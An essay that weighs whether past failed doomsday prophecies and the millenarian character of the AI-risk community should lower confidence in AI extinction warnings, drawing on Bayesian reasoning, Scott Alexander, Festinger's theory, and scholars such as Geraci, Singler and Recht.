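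No reference class is neutral, because whether AI belongs with flood prophecies or with invasive species depends on what AI is and what it will be able to do. The technical arguments are about those questions. A base rate is a sensible starting point for someone who hasn't examined the arguments, but it can't replace them.

### Warnings as evidence

The record of false alarms does affect how much a warning should count as testimony. Take someone who puts the risk of doom at 1 percent before hearing any warning. Suppose that people would sound the alarm in 90 percent of the worlds that are heading for doom, and also in 60 percent of the safe ones, because people are easily frightened. After hearing a warning, the risk is

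(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6) = 0.009 / 0.603 ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5 percent. The warning is worth something, but not much. Different assumptions give very different answers:

| Chance of warnings if doom is coming | Chance of warnings if the world is safe | Risk after hearing one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 1% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.7% |

Frequent false alarms can make a warning uninformative, as in the third row, but a warning is evidence of safety only if people warn less often when the danger is real than when it isn't. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that they do, because big disasters usually arrive unpredicted. That may be true of surprises such as a new disease. It is harder to believe about AI, because researchers who build a dangerous system have more signs of danger to notice than researchers who build a safe one.

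It also matters who gives the warning. Another commenter thought that high-status people who know little about a subject often start panics, but that this does not explain the warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio or Stuart Russell. If leading experts would warn of extinction in only 10 percent of cases where AI was safe, their warning raises the estimated risk from 1 percent to about 8 percent. Warnings from three such experts are not three independent pieces of evidence, though, because the experts know one another's arguments.

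The technical arguments are a separate matter, because Ehrlich's mistakes about food have no effect on what goals a training method gives an AI. If someone studies the evidence and finds it ten times more likely in a doomed world than in a safe one, the 1.5 percent becomes about 13 percent, or 0.15 percent if the evidence points just as strongly the other way. Either change is much larger than the one the warning produced.

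However, most people cannot assess that evidence, so the history matters more for them. *The Limits to Growth* came with graphs and a computer model, and Ehrlich convinced many educated readers. Someone who finds the case for AI doom persuasive has reason to trust that conviction less, because persuasive cases have often been wrong. Maciej Cegłowski made this point with the visitors in robes.

### The forecast that nobody could record

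Any list of extinction forecasts contains only failures, because nobody would be left to write the list if one had come true. This is a form of survivorship bias. We would see the same record of failures whether all 200 forecasts were baseless or humanity had been lucky 200 times.

Philosophers disagree about how much evidence our survival provides about the risk of extinction. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that our records understate the frequency of disasters that would have prevented us from existing, an effect they called the "anthropic shadow". On the strictest version of this view, our survival provides no evidence about the risk. The usual reply borrows an example from the philosopher John Leslie, in which a prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but still has good reason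 to think that they missed on purpose.

The reply seems right to the extent that some theories make our survival very unlikely. If each of 200 forecasts had had a 5 percent chance of coming true, humanity's chance of surviving them all would have been about 1 in 28,000, and a theory on which we were in little danger would explain our survival far better. But this settles little about AI, because hardly anyone thinks that the old prophecies had a 5 percent chance of coming true, or that AI could have killed everyone before the last few years.

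Critics can get around the problem more simply by checking predictions of lesser catastrophes. If Ehrlich had been right, billions of people would still have survived. An article from the Hoover Institution quotes an old forecast that the world would be 11 degrees colder by 2000, and many people would have survived that too. Because no selection effect hides successful predictions of this kind, the failed ones are evidence that people are bad at predicting disasters.

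This reply means the record of failure is no longer perfect, because a critic who counts failed predictions of lesser disasters also has to count those that partly came true. Seven years before a war that killed tens of millions of people, Baldwin predicted that aircraft would devastate cities and that European civilization would end. He was right about the cities, but he is on Palladium's list because civilization survived.

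### Scott Alexander and the coffee argument

A cruder form of the track record argument names one thing people once feared for no good reason and concludes that AI is safe too. After reading a long thread on past fears of coffee, Scott Alexander looked for a version of this argument that makes sense and could not find one (*Desperately Trying to Fathom the Coffeepocalypse Argument*, Astral Codex Ten, 2024). He compares it to arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

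It is unclear what general rule people who argue this way have in mind. They may mean that most technologies turn out well, but they also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. They may mean that the world never ends, but overpopulation was supposed to kill many people, not everyone. The fear of coffee fits neither rule. Alexander adds that some predictions of mass death did come true, and names the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS.

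The coffee story may also be meant to remind readers of other needless panics, such as those over marijuana and video games. Alexander responds with examples of dangers that people underestimated, including tobacco, leaded gasoline and the painkiller OxyContin. To use the rule that panics are usually baseless, someone would have to show that baseless panics outnumber neglected dangers, and as far as he knows, nobody has.

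He also considers how the example was chosen. If someone picked a past fear at random and it proved groundless, that would be slight evidence that other fears are groundless too. If someone searched for a groundless fear and found one, we would learn almost nothing, since everybody already knew that at least one existed.

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander finds the same fault in an argument from his own side. He had liked Stuart Russell's story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Szilard worked out how one could happen. The story is meant as a warning against calling superintelligence impossible. But one expert's mistake refutes only people who claim to be absolutely certain, and few do.

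Coffee is a poor example of a failed prediction anyway. Rulers feared that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and according to Alexander they did help to organize revolutions in England and France. algon33's *The doomers were right* makes the same argument about other supposedly foolish warnings. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make people memorize less. Some of its other examples are weaker, such as the claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. Where the examples are sound, the people who gave the warnings foresaw a real effect but exaggerated the harm or missed the benefits. A critic could reasonably expect the same of warnings about AI.

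The readers who replied to Alexander made better arguments than the thread he was attacking. One proposed that the real rule is to distrust alarms from people who profit when others believe them, such as a salesman who frightens a family into buying a lightning rod. This is a good rule for weighing testimony, and it explains why critics often bring up the funding of AI safety groups. Like the argument from incentives, it also applies to investors in AI.

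A stronger answer came from a reader whose acquaintance specifically distrusts experts' long-range predictions of catastrophe. On this view Alexander's examples don't help him, because nobody foresaw the Black Death or AIDS far enough ahead. This is the best defense of the argument, and Ehrlich's record supports it, but it justifies uncertainty rather than confidence that all will be well. Alexander had argued the year before, in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, that not knowing what a new technology will do is no reason to assume it is safe. In that post, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, he estimated the risk from AI at 33 percent.

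In a later essay Alexander argued that when a danger is growing, early warnings that fail should not discredit later ones. A reader objected on Astral Codex Ten that Alexander's choice of examples assumes the point in dispute, that AI will eventually become dangerous. The objection is half right, because Alexander's argument cannot show whether greater capability brings greater danger, which is what people who warn about AI and their critics disagree about. But nobody seriously disputes that AI is becoming more capable, so the past safety of weaker models is limited evidence about stronger ones.

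### Warnings that people heeded

Some successful warnings also distort the record because people remember them as false alarms. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gave the examples of the ozone layer and the Y2K computer bug, which climate skeptics cite as expert predictions of disaster that never came true.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart. This would release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, so each atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

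Other scientists could test their theory's predictions long before the worst harm would occur. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica, much larger than any model had predicted. In 1987 research aircraft flew into the depleted region and found that ozone was lowest where a reactive form of chlorine was most abundant. That same year, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out CFCs. Scientists now expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in about 2066. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world without the treaty, and in their model two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

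Palladium lists the replacement of CFCs among the problems that "the normal operation of industry" was able to solve. Companies did invent the substitutes, but governments had agreed to ban CFCs because of the warning that they were damaging the ozone layer. The warning helped prevent the disaster, so its absence is not evidence against warnings.

The ozone case does not show that AI doom claims are right. Molina and Rowland did not predict human extinction, and they described a chemical reaction that their critics could reproduce in a laboratory. Replacing CFCs was also fairly cheap. AI researchers have no comparable agreement on how the danger would arise or what would remove it.

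Y2K is a less clear case. Programmers had stored years as two digits, and many people feared that computers would fail when 1999 became 2000. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. But one commenter recalled expecting at least some damage from the small businesses that had done nothing to prepare, which the commenter estimated made up about a quarter of the economy. Those businesses were mostly fine too. Another reader suggested that their software suppliers had already fixed the problem for them. If not, the lack of damage would suggest that the danger had been exaggerated. This comparison was possible because some businesses ignored the warning and others could see what happened to them. Nobody could make the same comparison with an AI able to kill everyone, because it would threaten the countries that had heeded the warnings as much as those that had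 not.

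## Does the AI risk community resemble a millenarian movement, and would that count against its claims?

Scholars have compared ideas about AI with older beliefs about the end of the world since at least 2008, and some of the parallels they found are close. But most of their evidence comes from people who look forward to powerful AI, and several of the scholars decline to judge whether the predictions are true. Critics who use the resemblance to argue against AI doom claims usually omit both points.

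### What the scholars compared

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, began with popular science books about robots. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he named three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies.

*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) sets out the parallel in more detail, comparing the Book of Revelation, the letters of Paul and several Jewish texts with books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Moravec and Kurzweil complain that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die. They expect machines to surpass human intelligence soon, and people to escape death by copying their minds into computers. They also think that, with enough computing power, these minds could simulate the dead closely enough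 to bring them back. In their books evolution guarantees the new world, as God does in the ancient texts.

The resemblance is strong, but Moravec and Kurzweil were describing a future they wanted, so a critic who cites Geraci against Yudkowsky still has to show that people who fear AI believe the same things. Geraci also does not assess whether the predictions are true, writing that they shape public debate "whether or not they are plausible". For a book also called *Apocalyptic AI*, he interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of the online world Second Life, and interviews are better evidence of what a community believes than its bestsellers are.

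The sociologist James Hughes considered fear as well as hope in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008). Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, later wrote *Superintelligence*, so people worried about AI were themselves publishing the comparison with millenarian movements eight years before Cegłowski's talk.

Hughes classifies millennial beliefs by the role they give to human action. Premillennialists expect the world to get much worse before a redeemer arrives, and usually think nobody can change the outcome. Post-millennialists think people must first build a better world themselves. He lists four errors that anyone thinking about catastrophe can make: too much optimism, too much pessimism, fatalism, and the messianic belief that one person or project has a unique part in saving the world. Yudkowsky's early plan to save humanity by having a small institute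 build a superintelligence is a good example of the messianic error.

Hughes thinks these errors can distort how people think about a real danger. He writes that apocalyptic anxiety was "entirely warranted" during the Cuban missile crisis, and he says his chapter does not examine the evidence for any particular risk.

Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, studied present-day communities. In 2016 she attended a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain, where about 60 people, most of them young white men, discussed using technology to end suffering and death. When she suggested that their search for an ultimate standard of goodness sounded like talk about God, they strongly denied it.

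She also observed LessWrong, mostly by reading without taking part, and examined a 2010 thought experiment posted there called Roko's Basilisk. In it, a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky banned the topic, writing that the post had psychologically harmed some readers. Singler compares the idea to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible punishment for disbelief is infinite. Some LessWrong members also noticed this obvious parallel. But one post that the site's founder tried to suppress is weak evidence about what most members believed, or about people who work on AI policy today.

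In *Deus in Machina*, an interview with Farsight, Singler says that religious ideas enter speculation about the future through "epistemic osmosis". She calls her position methodologically agnostic, meaning that she studies beliefs without judging whether they are true. In a separate essay, she writes that AI enthusiasts, the "Boomers", rely on religious images such as salvation. She also writes that her worry about AI degrading human knowledge may put her closer to the "Doomers".

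Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, describes a six-stage story that most millenarian movements share and matches each stage to something people say about AI.

| Stage | Thelot's match in talk about AI |
|---|---|
| Soiled state | Human bodies and minds are flawed |
| Prophecy | AI will free people from their mortal bodies |
| Tribulation | People lose jobs and society is upended |
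| Existential risk | A superintelligence without human values could end humanity |
| Intervention | A researcher works out how to give AI the right values |
| Utopia | Abundance, life on other planets, and minds living in computers |

Thelot assembles this story from two rival camps, taking the prophecy and the utopia from optimists such as Kurzweil and the existential risk from people who fear AI. Some people, including Yudkowsky in 1999, have believed nearly all of it, but anyone can accept the existential risk and reject the rest. The pattern is also loose enough to fit real dangers such as asteroid impacts. One of Thelot's own examples of an intervention is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid.

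In *Prophetic memory*, Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) studied posts on X, books, interviews and press articles. They argue that technology executives, scientists and journalists unintentionally echo the Hebrew prophets by speaking of doom and salvation together. One of their examples is a 2017 post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called restoring optimism about the future a duty. Many politicians say the same, so the post is weak evidence of prophetic influence. And because they describe the influence as unconscious, nobody can disprove it by denying it.

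### Ben Recht on forecasts as company plans

In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026), a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares AI forecasts to millenarian prophecy and says he has spent more than a decade surrounded by a "millenarian death cult". He thinks this cult differs from earlier ones in using computers, whose charts and simulations make a prophecy look objective. He thinks World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, made Paul Ehrlich's fears about population look objective in the same way.

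Numbers can make a guess seem more authoritative than it is, as with the faulty curve published with *AI 2027*. But the forecasters found that mistake because they had a calculation to check, while Dorothy Martin's followers had no way to check her messages from space. Recht also says that climate activists use simulations, warn of exponential growth and think anyone who disagrees is an idiot, yet he is more sympathetic to them and calls their simulations compelling. If a compelling case can have all these features, they can't show that the case for AI doom comes from a cult.

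His criticism is stronger against p(doom) estimates than against timelines. Forecasters derive their timelines partly from measurements, such as how long a task AI can complete, but a p(doom) is mostly personal judgment. A reader who has just seen careful graphs about 2027 may assume that the extinction estimate is based on similar work.

Recht also calls scenarios such as *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts". He argues that they compile what engineers and executives say they intend to build, and that the writers get credit for foresight when companies then spend trillions of dollars building it.

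This is partly right. Todd found that readers could have forecast AI progress well by taking company leaders' promises and allowing some extra time. But plans can fail, and correctly judging that one will succeed is still a forecast. Events in 2025 moved at only about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, so *AI 2027* didn't simply repeat a schedule that the companies then met.

The description also doesn't fit the part of the scenario that critics compare with prophecy. In the worse ending, AI kills everyone, which no company has published as a goal. Recht says technologists want a machine god to rule the Earth, "either by killing us all or making us pets", but he gives no example of anyone who wants either. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, makes a more modest claim in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He has talked to people connected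 to OpenAI and Anthropic, and has come to believe that commitment to futurist ideas drives much of their reckless behavior.

If Recht is right about the plans, the comparison with failed prophecy becomes weaker. A warning about what rich companies are trying to build deserves more attention than a warning about an event that nobody is working towards, such as the flood predicted for 1954. Recht seems to accept this, since he ends by saying that the technologists' desires are what should scare us.

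### The five conditions applied to AI risk advocates

Festinger and his colleagues thought that believers would seek converts after a failed prophecy only under five conditions. These conditions are a better test than a general resemblance because each can be compared with what AI risk advocates have said and done.

Believers must be deeply convinced, and the belief must affect how they act. Yudkowsky and Soares clearly qualify, since they are close to certain and have made preventing AI doom their work. People like Hubinger, who puts the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, are a less clear case. He may be sure that a risk of this size deserves his whole career, but if the decade passes safely, he will have much less to explain away than Leland Jensen's followers did.

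They must also have taken a step that is hard to undo. Some people predicting AI doom have changed their lives because of it. Soares told The Atlantic in 2025 that he does not save for retirement because he does not expect the world to be around. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Greg Colbourn took on a debt of €20,000, due if the world survives 2027. *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity* (2026), a post on a personal blog, wrongly claims that none of them have made such changes.

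But these commitments are fairly mild. Soares could start saving again next month, while Jensen's followers went into debt to build shelters and some moved across the country. The hardest commitment to reverse seems to be reputational, because anyone who has published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would find it embarrassing to announce a change of mind. Other advocates have commitments that favor the opposite conclusion. Hubinger works for Anthropic, so he has a personal reason to hope that a company like it can build AI safely.

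The belief must be specific enough for events to refute it. Colbourn's bet meets this condition, but the claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book has no date. Shlegeris and Christiano gave probabilities with deadlines, and a safe year would count against those forecasts without refuting them. Jensen's followers shared a prediction for a specific minute of one evening, but people who worry about AI share no prediction that a single event could refute.

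Festinger's theory also requires that the prediction fail and that believers recognize the failure. For AI this has happened mainly with timelines. In 2025, for example, *AI 2027* publicly moved its dates later. The closest case involving a catastrophe is the nanotechnology disaster that Yudkowsky once feared, and Garfinkel knew of no public explanation for the missed date. Most advocates have not predicted a catastrophe for a date that has already passed, so the theory does not yet apply to them.

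The last condition, social support, fits best. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper about race and AI safety, describes the field as a dynamic but insular community. It developed mainly outside universities, and its members share terminology and methods and have overlapping sources of funding. Many of them also belong to effective altruism, whose members can pledge to give away at least a tenth of their income for the rest of their working lives. Singler calls this a form of secular tithing. Such support can change beliefs, and Lifland has said that spending time around people with shorter timelines was probably one reason his own shortened.

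Members also disagree in public, which fits the comparison less well, since Cegłowski's imagined cultists speak in unison. Garfinkel's criticism of Yudkowsky and the proposal to reconsider in 2028 both came from within the community. Members can hardly reassure one another about a belief while arguing over whether its probability is 5 percent or 95 percent. Still, much of the argument is about dates and percentages, among people who agree that the danger is serious. The Millerites also argued about dates, and most of them continued to expect Christ's return soon.

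### Salvation, prevention and outside concern

Millenarian movements usually promise something to their members. Martin's followers, for example, expected a spaceship to rescue them. AI doom claims contain no such promise. Yudkowsky predicts that if nobody stops the AI companies, everyone will die, including him.

In his chapter, Hughes found that few religious movements expected an end with nothing better to follow, because the promise of a better world motivates people far more than a certain bad end. The idea of a final catastrophe became popular only in more secular times, and since the arrival of nuclear weapons people have added one threat after another to the list of possible causes. On this point, AI doom claims are closer to the fear of nuclear war than to Miller's teaching.

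Critics answer that many people who warn about AI do hope for paradise if somebody builds AI correctly. Religion News Service quotes Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who wrote the 2025 book *The AI Con*: "nearly all AI Doomers think that AI development is a net good". This describes the company heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction and went on building AI, but not Colbourn, whose bet raised money for a campaign to pause AI, or people who think that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone.

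Someone who hopes AI will end disease and death has a motive to believe that it will soon be very powerful. Most arguments for doom rely on the same belief, so a critic can reasonably ask whether wishful thinking has influenced them. But this hope gives no one a motive to believe the further claim that AI will kill them.

The demand for prevention looks like another clear difference. People who fear AI ask for laws, treaties and pauses, whereas premillennialists do not campaign to postpone the Tribulation. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking for a pause.

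Calls for prevention distinguish AI warnings only from fatalistic prophecies. In a 2008 abstract for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*, Steve Rayner pointed out that prophecies of doom traditionally demand moral reform, often so that people can avert the disaster. In the Book of Jonah, for example, the people of Nineveh repent and God spares the city. Rayner thought that modern fears with a scientific basis still come with such demands.

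The remaining difference is in how prevention is supposed to work. Nineveh's repentance had no physical connection with its destruction, whereas a limit on training more powerful models would act on the supposed cause of the danger. Even people who reject the warning can work out what the limit would do. Hughes regards contempt for politics as a symptom of unhealthy millennialism, and by that standard a campaign for legislation is a good sign. But there is also fatalism in the community. In the same Atlantic article, Soares said that "we've run out of time" to develop adequate technical safeguards, although he was still trying to raise the alarm.

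Concern outside the community is harder for critics to explain. No meteorologist is reported to have shared Martin's fear of a flood, but Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who built their careers in mainstream AI research, share the concern about AI. Critics can reply that these scientists have since read the community's arguments, so they are not fully independent witnesses, and that people who helped create a technology may overestimate its power. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that the scientists belong to a sect, and a good argument would also spread from a small group to outside experts.

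### The genetic fallacy and its limit

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from instead of the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring structure because experiments support it, even though daydreams are a poor source of chemical theories.

Thelot describes the likeness between AI warnings and earlier prophecies, then infers that the warnings matter less to policymakers than to anyone curious about very old human fears. Thelot explains the argument that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might seize resources, but never says what is wrong with it. Very old fears can be about real dangers as easily as imaginary ones, so the likeness alone does not show that the argument is wrong.

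*Whose Safety?* cites an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that the AI safety movement has intellectual roots in eugenics. If they are right, outsiders should ask whose interests the movement tends to overlook. But no one can tell from this history whether training gives an AI dangerous goals.

Other critics explain the fear of AI through psychology or culture rather than religion. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records one speaker who attributed the fear to men's anxiety about losing status to smarter machines, and two who attributed it to fiction and culture. These explanations don't address the arguments for AI risk, and people who warn about AI can make the same mistake with skeptics. Six speakers in the study complained that complacency and denial were delaying safety work, which may be true of some skeptics but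 doesn't address their reasons.

The origin of a claim matters when nothing else supports it, as with Martin's prophecy of a flood. But readers can examine the arguments about AI without trusting the people who make them.

A p(doom) rests partly on stated reasons and partly on the judgment of the person giving it. When Christiano puts the risk of takeover at about 50 percent, outsiders can read his reasons, but few can work out from them why the number should be 50 rather than 5. Anything that might have distorted his judgment is therefore relevant, including the influence of friends, funders and employers.

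Statisticians have a simple way to show how much this can matter. Suppose that *n* people make estimates that are equally reliable, and that their errors have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means everyone makes the same mistake. The average of their estimates is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent estimates. If twenty people have errors with a correlation of 0.5, that is 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9. Adding another thousand people from the same community would not raise it above 2. Nobody has measured this correlation for p(doom), so the figure of 0.5 is only an illustration. It does show why an outsider should not be very impressed that many people who read the same websites agree.

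Agreement alone does not prove social pressure, since astronomers agree about the next eclipse because they share good evidence. To find out whether the pressure is real, outsiders could check whether people who lower their p(doom) lose friends or funding, and whether newcomers who have not yet studied the arguments move their estimates towards those of the people around them. Lifland's remark about his timeline is a small piece of evidence of this kind, and he deserves credit for volunteering it.

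If the pressure to conform is strong, an outsider should give the community's estimates less weight and rely more on other sources. Someone who thought the risk was 5 percent before hearing from the community, and then discovered that its members merely copy one another, should go back to 5 percent, not to zero.

### The same test for optimists and skeptics

Kurzweil fits the millenarian pattern better than most people who fear AI. In Religion Dispatches' *The Cult of Kurzweil*, Geraci describes a belief system that has its own sacred books, promises salvation, and encourages bodily practices, mostly designed to keep people alive until they can upload their minds. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, has also set a date for the Singularity, 2045, when he would be 97. According to Hughes, the technology writer Kevin Kelly observed that most people who predict this kind of escape from death expect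 it within their own lifetimes.

Kelly's pattern is a good reason to suspect that hope has influenced the date, but not to think that computers will stop improving or that nobody will ever copy a mind. People who object when critics dismiss AI doom as religion should not dismiss Kurzweil that way either. His forecasts, like anyone else's, should be judged by comparing them with what happened.

Skeptics have also made failed predictions. Todd's review includes Gary Marcus's dismissal of Eric Schmidt's forecast of rapid AI progress as "pure fantasy." The argument from incentives applies to Marcus too, since he has a reputation as a critic of AI forecasts and readers who expect him to keep criticizing them. Neither Marcus's bad miss nor Kokotajlo's late date makes either man the leader of a sect. It is more useful to ask whether they admit the error and what they change afterwards.

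Newport's skepticism would be harder to falsify. He writes that companies have no idea how to build superintelligence, that it may be impossible, and that it is "many, many key technical innovations away". A reader replied under the post that the best models scored no more than 2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning without language, in early 2026 and had completely solved it by September. Newport could rightly answer that a solved test is not superintelligence. But he gives no date and names no result short of superintelligence that would change his mind, so Andreessen's question about what would falsify the fear of AI applies equally to Newport's skepticism.

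Newport also argues that governments should step in because the people at these companies are "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably". Evidence about their character is relevant to that argument. A group convinced that humanity's fate depends on its winning a race may well take risks with other people's safety, and Newport cites OpenAI's hacking experiments in the summer of 2026. But how strange the group's members seem has no bearing on whether superintelligence is possible.
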